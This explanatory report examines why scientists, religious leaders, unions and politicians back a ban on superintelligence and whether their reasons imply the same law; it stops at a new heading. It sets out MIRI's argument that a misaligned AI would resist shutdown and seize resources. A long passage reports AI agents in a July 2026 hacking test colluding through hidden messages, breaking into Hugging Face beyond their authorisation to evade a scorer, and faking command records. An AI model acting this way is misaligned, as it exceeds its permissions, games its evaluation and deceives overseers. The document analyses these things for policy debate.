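# Why different groups want superintelligence stopped, and whether their reasons lead to the same policy

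## The shared demand and who signed it

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. Many leading AI companies say they mean to build it. Since October 2025, a campaign to ban its development has brought together people who agree on little else: AI scientists, evangelical pastors, trade unionists, parents' groups, progressive Democrats and right-wing populists.

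The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published the two documents that state the shared demand: the Statement on Superintelligence ("the Statement") on 22 October 2025 and the Pro-Human AI Declaration ("the Declaration") on 4 March 2026. The demand reached Congress in September 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Its supporters have different reasons. Some think superintelligence could kill everyone. Others object that it would degrade the human person, take people's jobs, harm children, or give a few technology companies control of the country. People can sign a petition without choosing among these reasons, but a legislator drafting a law might have to choose, because the reason for a ban affects what it should cover and when, if ever, it should end.

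### The Statement

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* makes its demand in one sentence. Its signatories call for a conditional ban, which would prohibit developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The sentence includes no date, penalty or enforcing body, and doesn't specify who would certify the consensus or measure the buy-in. A short context paragraph above it lists worries ranging from economic obsolescence and lost liberties and dignity to national security and human extinction. The list is unranked, and a signatory can share one of these worries without sharing the others.

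Scientists could in principle agree that a system is safe, but they have no special standing on whether people want a machine to do their work or raise their children. The buy-in condition matters because it lets people with such worries refuse, though only collectively. Once the scientists and a large enough share of the public were content, the ban would end, even if some people still thought superintelligence was wrong in itself.

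The Statement and the institute's press release define superintelligence differently. The press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines it as AI that can outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks. The Statement's context paragraph is stricter, requiring AI that can "significantly" outperform all humans on "essentially all" of them. A system that beat every human expert at three quarters of cognitive tasks and failed at the rest would meet only the press release's definition.

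Narrow AI is at the opposite end. It is built for one kind of task, such as protein design, and lacks general ability. The campaign is friendly to it. Hardin contrasts superintelligence with controllable tools for specific problems in health, energy and education, as do several of the signatories Hardin quotes.

A great deal of software falls between the two, including the general-purpose chatbots and coding agents that companies sell today. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads the Statement as leaving such software alone and forbidding only actions with a substantial chance of directly bringing about superintelligence.

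Developers train a model by running data through it and adjusting its parameters, also called weights, which are the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Some developers keep the weights private, while others release them as open weights, which anyone can download, run and alter. Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI. Neither the Statement nor the Declaration uses the terms "open weights" or "compute", but a law could hardly avoid them, because regulators can measure compute and nobody can recall weights once they are public.

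The Future of Life Institute, which organised the Statement, was founded in 2014 and works on what it regards as extreme, large-scale risks from technology. Its president at the time of the Statement was Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who does AI research. In March 2023 the Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Later that year another non-profit, the Center for AI Safety, published a single sentence saying that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed it. Mowshowitz considers the 2025 Statement more prescriptive than the extinction sentence and much narrower than the pause letter. More important for this report, the Statement proposes one policy and lists many reasons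 for it, while the extinction sentence gave one reason and no policy.

That helps to explain who signed. The first signatories included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and the conservative media figures Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck. They also included Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim signed, as did Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI. So did Steve Wozniak, Richard Branson, Mary Robinson, Prince Harry and Meghan, and five Nobel laureates. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

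The signatories' comments, which Hardin collected for the launch, already show different concerns, and it is hard to see one outcome satisfying all three of the people quoted here. Russell wrote that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Moore called the creation of superintelligent machines "unacceptably dangerous and immoral", and also unnecessary. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt objected to products already on sale, complaining of AI that grooms children and makes fortunes from advertising.

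The breadth of the list shows that some people in each of these camps are willing to sign. It is weaker evidence about the camps as a whole, since the institute chose whom to approach. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* pointed out that Moore was one of Donald Trump's earliest supporters, while Trump's science and AI officials were dismissing talk of existential risk. (The article discloses that the institute is a donor to Transformer's publisher.) The signature totals are also a weak guide. The Statement's site has shown 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō, while a list of open letters on the Future of Life Institute's site appears to give 134,015.

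The launch took place on 22 October 2025, although the institute's copy of the press release is now dated 27 March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the news on the day of the launch.

### The Declaration

The Declaration is longer and was written differently. According to Hardin (2026), in *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*, coalition members wrote it over several in-person workshops and then met in New Orleans to ratify it. The document dates that meeting to 26 to 28 January 2026. About 90 people came to a Marriott hotel, and the organisers kept the guest list secret, so nobody knew who else was coming until they arrived. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026), which the Institute for Family Studies excerpted on its site, describes a gathering of church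 leaders, conservative academics, union representatives, veterans of the effort to draft Sanders for president, and pro-Trump commentators. A Pro-Human Assembly followed in September 2026.

The 33 principles they ratified fall under five themes: keeping humans in charge of AI; preventing monopolies and other concentrations of power; protecting childhood, family and other parts of human life; safeguarding personal liberty; and holding AI companies to account. Only one principle, "No Superintelligence Race", covers superintelligence, and it falls under the first theme. It repeats the Statement's demand and both conditions with one small change. The Statement requires consensus that superintelligence *will* be done safely, while the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) requires consensus that it *can* be. Perhaps nobody meant anything by the change, but scientists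 might agree that a safe method exists while doubting that any company would use it. That would meet the Declaration's scientific condition but not the Statement's.

Most of the other principles concern AI that people already use. Under these principles, companies should test chatbots before release for effects such as increased suicidal thinking, as drug makers test drugs. They should label content that people could mistake for human work, and they must not exploit children through emotional attachment. Executives should face criminal penalties for prohibited systems aimed at children or for catastrophic harm. AI systems should never have legal personhood, and AI companies should get no government bailouts. A parents' group or a union could find most of what it wanted in these principles and accept the superintelligence clause along with them.

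Signing the Declaration is also a loose form of assent, since signatories only "agree with the spirit" of its principles. The preamble, which warns of a "race to replace" humans, bears only the Future of Life Institute's name. A signature on the Declaration is therefore weaker evidence of support for banning superintelligence than a signature on the Statement, which contains only the ban. Because the same institute organised both texts, the clause's reappearance in the Declaration does not show that a second group arrived at the demand independently.

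The Declaration, however, was also endorsed by institutions, which usually have members to answer to. The endorsers include the Institute for Family Studies, the American Federation of Teachers, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute (the technology arm of the main American union federation), the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, Parents RISE! and Progressive Democrats of America. Bannon, Beck and Rice appear again as individuals, this time with Ralph Nader.

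### Agreement without a shared reason

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this sort of arrangement an incompletely theorized agreement. People agree on an outcome, and perhaps on a modest explanation for it, without agreeing on the deeper reasons. *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (Sunstein, 1994) gives the example of protecting endangered species. Some people support protection because they think we owe something to nature as such, while others support the same rule because species keep ecosystems stable or because an obscure plant might turn out to be a medicine.

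Sunstein thinks this is a strength. People don't need a theory to agree, and they agree faster when they don't have to settle first principles. They can also work together without attacking each other's most basic commitments, which he counts as a form of mutual respect. In this campaign, Bannon does not have to concede anything about economics to Progressive Democrats of America, and an atheist computer scientist can sign next to a pastor without having to discuss the soul.

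How much a disagreement matters depends on where it occurs. Sunstein observes that people may share a general principle but disagree about cases, as when they agree that murder is wrong but disagree about abortion. They may instead agree on a result but disagree about the theory behind it. Drivers can accept a speed limit of 60 miles per hour, and accept that it applies to a particular defendant, without agreeing on what punishment is for. Or people may agree on a mid-level rule while disagreeing about both its foundations and its application.

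The Statement names a result, a ban on building superintelligence, but it is less precise than the speed limit, which includes a number. Reasonable signatories could differ on what "superintelligence", "broad scientific consensus" and "strong public buy-in" mean. The Statement is therefore closer to the middle kind of agreement, since signatories can disagree about why to have a ban, what it covers and how long it lasts. Sunstein's nearest parallel is the American regulatory statute in which legislators agree only that rules must be "feasible" or must leave "a margin of safety", the same type of phrase as the Statement's "safely and controllably". People who were not parties to the agreement, such as agency staff and judges, then have to decide what those words mean.

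The Declaration is even more abstract. It is somewhat like a constitution. Sunstein (2007) argues in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* that constitutions depend on agreement about broad formulas such as freedom of speech. In the 1994 lectures, Sunstein doubted the liberal hope, which he quotes from the political philosopher Joshua Cohen, that shared abstract principles can unite a divided democracy. Cohen is among the signatories on the website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026).

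Critics noticed the missing detail within days of the Statement's launch. Mowshowitz records an exchange between Tegmark and Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst who thought the Statement counterproductive. Ball argued that people would not enjoy signing any workable version of the policy, because stopping superintelligence everywhere might take a global body with enormous power. He said he would have kept quiet had the text read "we shouldn't do this ever", but he objected to a ban that lasts until someone proves safety, because he could not see how existing research would continue under it. Tegmark replied that people rightly demanded an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to put into practice.

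Tegmark's analogy is a good defence of publishing the Statement. A movement can reasonably say what it wants before it has a bill, and several people who signed in October 2025 said they were doing that. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called it basically common sense and said it was not a detailed policy. Nate Soares, another prominent voice on extinction risk, signed it even though he would have written a different text. The analogy is less helpful for deciding on a specific policy. Someone eventually had to pick an age for child labour, and a person who cared about schooling might have picked a different age from a person who cared about adult wages.

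Two questions apply to each reason for banning superintelligence, whether that reason is extinction, human dignity, jobs, children, or national self-rule. The first is whether a safe superintelligence would still be unacceptable. If so, a scientific consensus on safety should not be enough to end the ban. The second is whether banning superintelligence alone would remove the harm. If not, the ban has to cover less capable systems too, or the signatory needs some further law.

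Several audiobook narrators have signed the Declaration. Suppose one of them signed because publishers might replace her with a synthetic voice. Making superintelligence safe would not answer her objection, because a perfectly safe system that read novels as well as she does, for almost nothing, would still take her work. The ban would not protect her either, because narrow AI is enough to imitate a voice. Her reason for signing is sincere, but the law she most needs is one about synthetic voices. Russell, by contrast, says he wants adequate safety measures for superintelligence, so safety would answer his objection, and the ban covers the technology he is concerned about.

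## Extinction and loss of control

Russell says he backs the Statement because superintelligence, according to its own developers, has a significant chance of causing human extinction. People often confuse extinction with loss of control, which means that people can no longer correct or shut down an AI system. Extinction is the worst outcome that could follow, and many people take loss of control seriously without expecting it to kill everyone.

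### The argument

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, has made the case at length. Its president, Nate Soares, and co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI's *The Problem* begins by claiming that nothing stops AI progress at the human level. In the board game Go, AI went within a year from losing to the weakest professionals to never losing to the best. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and a developer who wants ten times the computing power can often just connect ten times as many chips. AI that is good at AI research could also speed up work on its successors. MIRI concludes that a system able to do everything the best scientists do won't stay at their level for long.

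MIRI expects a superintelligent system to pursue goals, meaning that it would keep steering the world toward a particular outcome despite obstacles, whether or not it wants anything. The chess program Stockfish already behaves this way. If an opponent blocks its attack, it finds another way to win, and it can't be persuaded to ease off. Long, messy jobs require the same persistence because plans go wrong and have to be repaired. AI companies are trying to build persistent systems because there is a lot of demand for them.

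Nobody knows how to control which goals an AI ends up with. Developers adjust a model's parameters until its behaviour scores well in training, rather than specifying its aims directly, and many different aims could produce the same good scores. MIRI compares this to evolution, which selected our ancestors for passing on their genes and produced people who like sugar and fat. Those tastes were a decent guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. Researchers distinguish between picking the right goal for an AI (outer alignment) and getting any chosen goal into it (inner alignment). MIRI considers both unsolved, and inner alignment the more basic problem. Its main worry is therefore that developers can't yet give an AI the goal they choose, rather than that an AI will follow a badly chosen goal too literally.

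A persistent system with the wrong goal would resist correction, because it is less likely to achieve that goal if people switch it off or give it a different one. MIRI imagines an AI whose goal is to move a ball up a hill. A person standing in the way is an obstacle, just as a wall would be, and so is a person reaching for the off switch, even if the AI has no survival instinct. The system would also tend to gather resources and influence, since they help with almost any goal, and people need the same resources.

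Engineers usually learn from failures, which is how companies made today's chatbots usable. But if a system can out-plan its makers, a bad enough failure would leave nobody alive to learn from it. MIRI argues that testing beforehand doesn't solve this problem, because a capable system could behave well in a test and differently afterwards. Its research leaders estimate the chance of extinction at over 90 per cent if governments don't intervene soon.

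### Which steps people dispute

Hinton's figures are lower, and they have varied. MIRI quotes him saying he would tell governments there was a 10 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years, and on another occasion that he actually thought the risk was above 50 per cent.

Such gaps are understandable, because the argument holds only if every step does. Suppose the four steps are that people build AI far more capable than themselves, it pursues long-term goals, those goals are wrong, and people fail to correct it in time. Someone who gives each step an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, gets about 41 per cent overall. Getting to 90 per cent requires more than 97 per cent at each step. A sceptic who gives each step even odds still gets about 6 per cent, which is a lot when the outcome is everybody dying. Bengio told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours (2026),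 in *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, that even a 1 per cent chance of something going really badly wrong is unacceptable to him.

As that title suggests, Bengio doubts the claim that nobody can get the aims right. In January he told Fortune (2026) that he had become more optimistic "by a big margin" over the past year because his research suggested a technical solution. His non-profit, LawZero, is developing a design called Scientist AI. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, the design can reuse much of current technology but changes the training objective and the format of the data. Scientist AI would serve first as a guardrail on other companies' systems, and later as an agent itself. Critics doubt that the approach would be as solid in practice as in theory, and think it may come too late to matter. LawZero has raised about $35 million,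 and a frontier model would cost billions.

Yudkowsky generally says that good news about alignment doesn't change the outcome. The Decoder reported that he compares being asked about such news to asking a physicist whether any recent discovery has changed his mind about rocks falling off cliffs. This is a weak answer to Bengio. MIRI itself expects that there are ways, in principle, to build AI without these defects, so whether Bengio has found one is a question for research, not one already settled by the laws of physics. The objection about time and money is stronger, because companies racing with present methods could reach superintelligence before anyone finishes building the alternative.

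Other sceptics doubt that AI will ever be capable enough for any of this. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* recalls that they once said the danger depended on "magically" getting billions of dollars of computing power or scaling AI up a thousandfold, and that companies then raised the billions by ordinary means. This is a fair criticism of the sceptics' record, but it can't show that the remaining steps will also be achieved.

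Opponents of the Act in Washington mostly don't dispute these premises. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology-policy think tank, called a ban a "profound mistake" in a statement that ITIF (2026) issued when Sanders and Casar announced the bill. He pointed to medical breakthroughs, productivity and lower costs for families. Someone worried about extinction can grant these benefits and reply that most of them don't need superintelligence. To answer that, Castro would have to argue either that the risk is tiny or that less capable AI can't deliver the benefits.

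### The break-in at Hugging Face

Until this year the evidence for loss of control came mostly from experiments designed to look for it, so critics could say that the researchers had staged the situation. MIRI cites work from January 2024 in which Anthropic trained a model with secret instructions and found that it kept them hidden during testing. Bengio told Fortune about experiments in which a model might let a person die rather than give up its goals.

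In July 2026, an unstaged incident began while OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents through a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a particular program through a particular flaw and bring back a hidden string of data, the "flag", as proof. Some tasks were accidentally impossible. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they all drew software from one internal store, and an agent stuck on an impossible task found that it could leave messages there in folder names. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted roughly 1,200 agents using this message board between 8 and 13 July in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, and ended up running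 their own code on its servers.

The agents broke into Hugging Face largely to look for information about an automated scorer. They already had the answers, because within hours they had worked out how the test generated its flags. But in the reasoning METR read, which the agents wrote out as they worked, they assumed that the scorer would check each agent's transcript and reject a flag obtained by cheating. Among 100 agents that joined at the busiest hour, 97 gave learning about the scorer as a reason, and for about 60 it was the main one. About 30 were mainly after task solutions or other agents' records.

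As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never used such a check. Any of the agents could have submitted its flag and passed.

Much of this fits MIRI's account. The agents kept trying when the task turned out to be impossible, and 66 of the 100 were interested in credentials or shared infrastructure, which are useful for almost any purpose. They also understood their instructions. One noted that the user had authorised only the target server, but METR found that such hesitations very rarely changed what an agent did.

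Resistance to shutdown is harder to find. Several agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their own runs, because the results would help the others. When Hugging Face cut off access, one agent blamed a busy server and decided to wait. This is consistent with MIRI's argument, which holds that staying switched on matters to an AI only as a means to a goal, since some of these agents had concluded that their own tasks were already lost. Still, the most serious incident on record contains little of the behaviour the extinction argument most depends on. Ryan Greenblatt (2026) of Redwood Research, one of the three investigators, adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They were trying to fool a scoring program. But the same methods would work on people, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained faked records of commands, which a human investigator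 would read.

The motive figures are rough because AI models did the classifying and the investigators had no time to check it in detail. OpenAI also set the limits of the inquiry, which left out the attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

Politicians have used the incident more freely. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a release from Sanders's office on 3 September, quotes an agent's line "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." METR's report shows an agent agreeing to end its run early so that the others could learn how the scorer worked, but in the press release the line sounds like a suicide pact. The release also points out, with better support, that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach.

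It also says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each promised to stop or pause if their technology advanced beyond their safeguards, and that none has taken meaningful steps to keep the promise. This is a little unfair to OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the company had paused parts of its training for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face and four other services, and that its largest planned runs of one kind of training were still on hold.

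When Sanders asked the companies to pause in August, he cited both incidents in which models "went rogue", as Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026) puts it, and new viruses that researchers had made with AI. The viruses are a different problem because people used AI to design them. The danger is that somebody with worse intentions will do the same, and a system that perfectly obeys its user wouldn't prevent that.

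### Who wants what

Yudkowsky and Soares want an international halt. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on their book's website, says a ban on frontier AI (the most advanced systems) would need strict enforcement, including against countries that disagree. Yudkowsky rejects policies that depend on forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive. The Statement asks for less, but Mowshowitz reports that Soares signed it to avoid "the narcissism of small differences".

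Russell and Bengio put the burden of proof on whoever wants to build superintelligence. This fits Russell's remark that the Statement is "not a ban", because a company that could show its system was safe would be free to go ahead. In his comment for the launch, which Hardin collected, Bengio refers to how "to safely advance toward superintelligence". He treats it as a goal people might reasonably have, but he would first require scientists to work out how to design systems that cannot harm people, whether through their own misbehaviour or through malicious use.

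The security signatories argue from prudence. Mark Beall, whom the Center for AI Safety lists as a former director of AI strategy and policy at the US Department of Defense, wrote that when researchers warn of extinction and technology leaders build bunkers, "prudence demands we listen". You can accept this without accepting every step of MIRI's argument. Military planners routinely prepare for dangers they think unlikely, as long as the warning is credible and nobody can rule the danger out. Mullen may think the same way, but this is a guess from his career, since the launch release has no comment from him.

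Jon Wolfsthal, who held a senior post on the National Security Council, wrote that developers and their funders must know that artificial general intelligence cannot escape human control before anyone unleashes it. People usually use that term for AI of roughly human ability, so his condition could apply well before superintelligence. But "unleashed" suggests release, so the condition may not cover testing, and in July the agents got out while OpenAI was still testing them.

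Some of the people building these systems agree. Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed the Statement, according to the Future of Life Institute, and some current company employees endorsed the Act in September. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, objected to "playing such games" with a technology that could turn out extremely well or extremely badly. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome on the current path (Joey Cappelletti, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Associated Press, 2026). Scholz supported a ban "for the foreseeable future", while the Act would make it permanent.

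On 28 July a much larger group of more than 1,200 employees published a letter with a milder request. "Pacing the Frontier" asks the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Fortune, 2026). Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that both companies have endorsed it and calls it the most important open letter in years. The letter is evidence that the worry is common inside the industry, but not that its signatories want a ban, since someone can want the ability to slow development without wanting to stop it.

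### What a law built on this reason would cover

A safe superintelligence would satisfy nearly everyone in this group, including the people who sound most absolute. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft agreement between the United States and China says the agreement is meant to gain time, partly for research into "the safe design of superhuman minds". So the extinction argument supports a conditional ban. It is harder to say what would prove a system safe. If a capable system could pass every test and misbehave later, as MIRI believes, then good test results can't end the ban, and somebody would need to understand the system well enough to know why it was safe. Bengio thinks he sees a way to do this. If he persuaded most of his colleagues but not Yudkowsky, the Statement's condition of "broad scientific consensus" would arguably be met, even though some of its signatories would believe that everyone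 was about to die.

Wiblin reports that Bengio now thinks catastrophic misuse and the concentration of power may be even more likely than accidental loss of control. A superintelligence that always obeyed its owner would solve the problem MIRI describes, but Bengio would still worry that the owner might misuse it or use it to concentrate power.

Banning superintelligence alone would remove most of the harm, if the ban held, because the route to extinction is through a system that can out-plan everybody. AI-designed viruses would remain a danger, and so would smaller losses of control like the one in July. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* seems to be aimed at this planning ability, since it defines superintelligence to include any system that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, whether or not it beats people at most other things.

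A ban designed to prevent extinction or loss of control would still allow much of the AI that other signatories oppose. It would not cover programs that imitate audiobook narrators or apps that keep lonely children talking late into the night, because neither could take over the world. MIRI's draft, the strictest proposal in this camp, expressly permits narrow AI for medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation, so it would allow the automation that a factory worker might have signed to prevent.

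The same draft strictly limits activities that hardly concern the unions or the churches. It would prohibit any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. By 2025 developers had trained an estimated 30 or so models with more than ten times that amount, beginning with GPT-4. The cap is so low partly because developers can't reliably predict what a new model will be able to do until they have trained it, so they might accidentally cross a limit set just short of superintelligence. Better algorithms and chips let people do more with less computing power, which would weaken the cap, so the draft also restricts research on both. A graduate student who found a way to train general-purpose models at a tenth of the cost could be breaking the rules even without training anything dangerous.

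Russell's version need not go that far. If developers have to prove safety before building, a regulator could judge systems one at a time and leave the student alone. This works only if the regulator can recognise a dangerous system before it is built, or at least before it gets out. MIRI argues for the stricter rule on the grounds that nobody can do this.

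## Human dignity and religious views of the person

If the regulator Russell proposes existed and correctly found a superintelligence safe, Russell would have what he asked for. Johnnie Moore, the evangelical leader who called the creation of such machines immoral, might still want it stopped, as might a Catholic who thinks people should never hand certain decisions to a machine, however well it behaves. Objectors like these start from the belief that human worth does not depend on intelligence or usefulness.

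### From worth to an objection

The Vatican applied this claim to AI in *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note that two of its departments issued with Pope Francis's approval. On this view, people have worth because God created them in his image. An unborn child, an unconscious patient and an old person in pain have as much worth as anyone, even if they cannot work. The Vatican warns against valuing people for the tasks they can perform, which it calls functionalism, and thinks equating human intelligence with AI encourages this.

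The claim that human worth doesn't depend on ability gives no reason by itself to ban superintelligence, because a more capable machine can't reduce that worth. An unconscious patient, for example, keeps the same dignity however capable machines become. Believers might even have less to fear from superintelligence than people who take pride in humans being the most intelligent beings on the planet. An objection based on dignity also needs a claim about what people would do to each other, or to themselves, once such a machine existed.

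The Vatican also warns that human labour may lose its economic value as AI grows more powerful, and that a society devoted to efficiency would then treat people as a cost to cut. *Pope Leo at UNESCO* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Francis's successor, Leo XIV, warned in Paris in September 2026 that we now judge people by their efficiency. In such a society, people would keep their worth, but employers and governments would act as if they had none. Superintelligence would make that mistake very tempting, because it would outdo everyone at most mental work.

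Another objection concerns responsibility. The Vatican holds that only a human being can be a moral agent, someone who chooses freely and answers for the choice. On this view, if officials let a machine decide whom to bomb, people die without anyone having really made the decision. Officials would be more willing to hand the decision to a superintelligence, since it might choose better than they would, but they would have no more right to do so.

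The charge of idolatry applies most directly to a superior mind. The Vatican says that some people who have drifted from God look to AI for meaning. The Bible mocks idols for having mouths that cannot speak, and AI may be more seductive because it does speak, or seems to. The Vatican adds that people who worshipped AI would really be worshipping humanity, which made it, and would end up enslaved to their own work. Part of this argument doesn't depend on belief in God. A public that took its purposes from a machine because the machine was cleverer would lose something by no longer choosing them for itself, even if the advice was good.

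All these harms can happen well before superintelligence. Leo's examples of people being reduced to data points are target lists and border databases, and the Vatican's note discusses people who turn to AI for companionship. So a ban on superintelligence alone would prevent only the extreme version of each harm.

The Vatican also denies that AI is intelligent in the way people are, and adds that even a future system that seemed truly intelligent would only be performing functions. This is a claim about what AI is rather than what it can do, and the Vatican accepts that AI can already surpass people in some fields. The Statement defines superintelligence by performance, so a machine could meet that definition without thinking at all in the Vatican's sense. The Vatican's view therefore offers no reassurance to anyone worried about extinction, since MIRI's argument doesn't depend on whether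 the machine has an inner life.

### What the Vatican asks for

The main text of *Antiqua et Nova* uses the word "superintelligence" once, reporting that some researchers expect it, some people fear it could eclipse the human person, and others welcome it. The Vatican recommends no policy on superintelligence. It says the risk to humanity's survival "demands serious attention", but it considers the misuse of AI by malicious people more pressing.

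The Vatican's note does repeat Francis's call to prohibit the use of lethal autonomous weapons, which pick and strike targets without a person's direct involvement. It also calls for a clear stand against any technology that "inherently" threatens human life and dignity. A Catholic who wanted superintelligence banned could argue that it belongs in that class, but that conclusion is not in the note.

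Leo has gone further than the note. He devoted his first encyclical, a formal letter of papal teaching titled *Magnifica Humanitas*, to AI, and launched it in May 2026 beside Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic. In it he called for robust regulation and a slowdown, according to Winfield's *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not ‘fake news’*. On his flight home from France in September, reporters asked him about catastrophic risks, which Donald Trump had called a hoax. Leo said people should take the experts' concerns seriously, but added that he was not in panic mode and slept at night.

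Matthew Sanders, who runs a company that builds AI products for the Catholic Church, told Religion News Service in 2025 that a pope who asked for a halt would "basically just be wasting his time", because the United States and China were racing each other. His prediction is about whether anyone would listen and doesn't address whether the pope would be right. It has become slightly less convincing since then, because by September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had endorsed calls for a slowdown, as The News International's *Pope Leo warns of AI apocalypse, urges strict global ethics oversight* (2026) reported.

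Paolo Benanti, the priest and papal adviser who signed the Statement, responded to those calls by saying that this was not "day zero for the Holy See". He said AI could change society in ways that are "very hard to predict". That is a reason for caution, but it doesn't imply that a superior mind is wrong in itself. Benanti also signed in a personal capacity, so his signature doesn't commit the Vatican to a ban.

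On 30 October Pope Leo addressed AI researchers at a Vatican meeting organised by the Pontifical Academy for Life and the Future of Life Institute. Russell and Tegmark took part. According to Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*, Leo said that the future of AI is not predetermined, that machines are tools and not persons, that people must never delegate certain decisions, and that technology must serve the common good. His last point was that we already know many of the right ethical principles but lack institutions, especially international ones, to put them into practice.

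None of the five is a ban on superintelligence. The nearest is the first, in which Leo says we have a responsibility to "guide, change and, when necessary, reject" AI's applications (Marcus, 2026, *Report from the Vatican*). Leo added that a reliable system that serves people is worth more than an exceptionally powerful one whose consequences nobody can adequately foresee or control. That would count against the superintelligence Russell fears, but perhaps not against one that people understood and controlled. He was more specific about autonomous weapons, urging governments to move towards prohibiting them (Silverman, 2026, *Pope Leo says AI 'must be disarmed' ahead of weapons talks*).

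Leo and Russell disagree, at least in emphasis, about what is missing. Russell wants developers to demonstrate safety, which they can't yet do. Leo wants institutions that can hold the technology to moral purposes, and a proof of safety wouldn't create those. The two men are allies for now partly because neither has what he wants. The alliance is also partly the institute's work, since it helped to organise this meeting and both of the campaign's documents.

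### Wrong in itself, or wrong without limits

Evangelical churches have no single authority like the Vatican. The campaign's clearest evangelical statements on superintelligence are short comments by Moore and Walter Kim, two leaders who signed both documents. Moore's organisation, the Congress of Christian Leaders, also endorsed the Declaration, but Hardin mentions the National Association of Evangelicals only as Kim's affiliation. Neither comment should be read as the position of evangelicals in general.

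Moore wants companies to develop powerful AI tools rapidly, to cure diseases and solve practical problems. He objects to "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control", and calls creating them dangerous, immoral and "completely unnecessary". Better engineering could resolve the objection about danger, and evidence could show that superintelligence is necessary after all, for example if narrow AI turned out to be unable to cure some disease. Neither would satisfy somebody who thought that making a superior mind was immoral in itself.

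Moore lists immorality separately from danger, which suggests that he would object even to a safe superintelligence. Many religious people would recognise that view as theirs. He may instead mean that building superintelligence is immoral only because nobody can control it, in which case he would accept a safe one and agrees with Russell.

The stronger view does not fit the Statement's two conditions, because a signatory who thinks that building a superior mind is wrong in itself would oppose even a safe and popular one. She can still sensibly sign, since she would prefer a ban that might end to no ban. But she wants a permanent ban, and if scientists ever agreed that superintelligence was safe and the public supported it, she would have to campaign against many of her fellow signatories. Her answer to the second question is that banning superintelligence would be enough, since the wrong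 lies in building it.

Kim warns against racing to build superintelligence "without clear and morally informed parameters", which he says could undermine AI's "incredible potential" to relieve suffering. He also objects to rushing to build machines "we cannot control". A safe superintelligence might therefore be acceptable to him, though safety alone wouldn't be enough. The Statement doesn't require moral limits. If a superintelligence faithfully obeyed a government that was persecuting a church, scientists could truthfully certify it as controllable. Public buy-in might prevent this, but perhaps not if the church was unpopular.

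Kim's reason therefore leads to a longer list of rules, something like the Declaration, with the superintelligence clause as one item. Other religious conservatives seem to be heading the same way. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* describes a camp of AI sceptics, many of them influenced by Christian social thought, who received Leo's encyclical warmly. The proposals it reports are sometimes vague, and its examples are limits on children's access to chatbots and on building data centres. Those would apply to AI people already use, and a data-centre limit would slow superintelligence only indirectly.

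### The secular version

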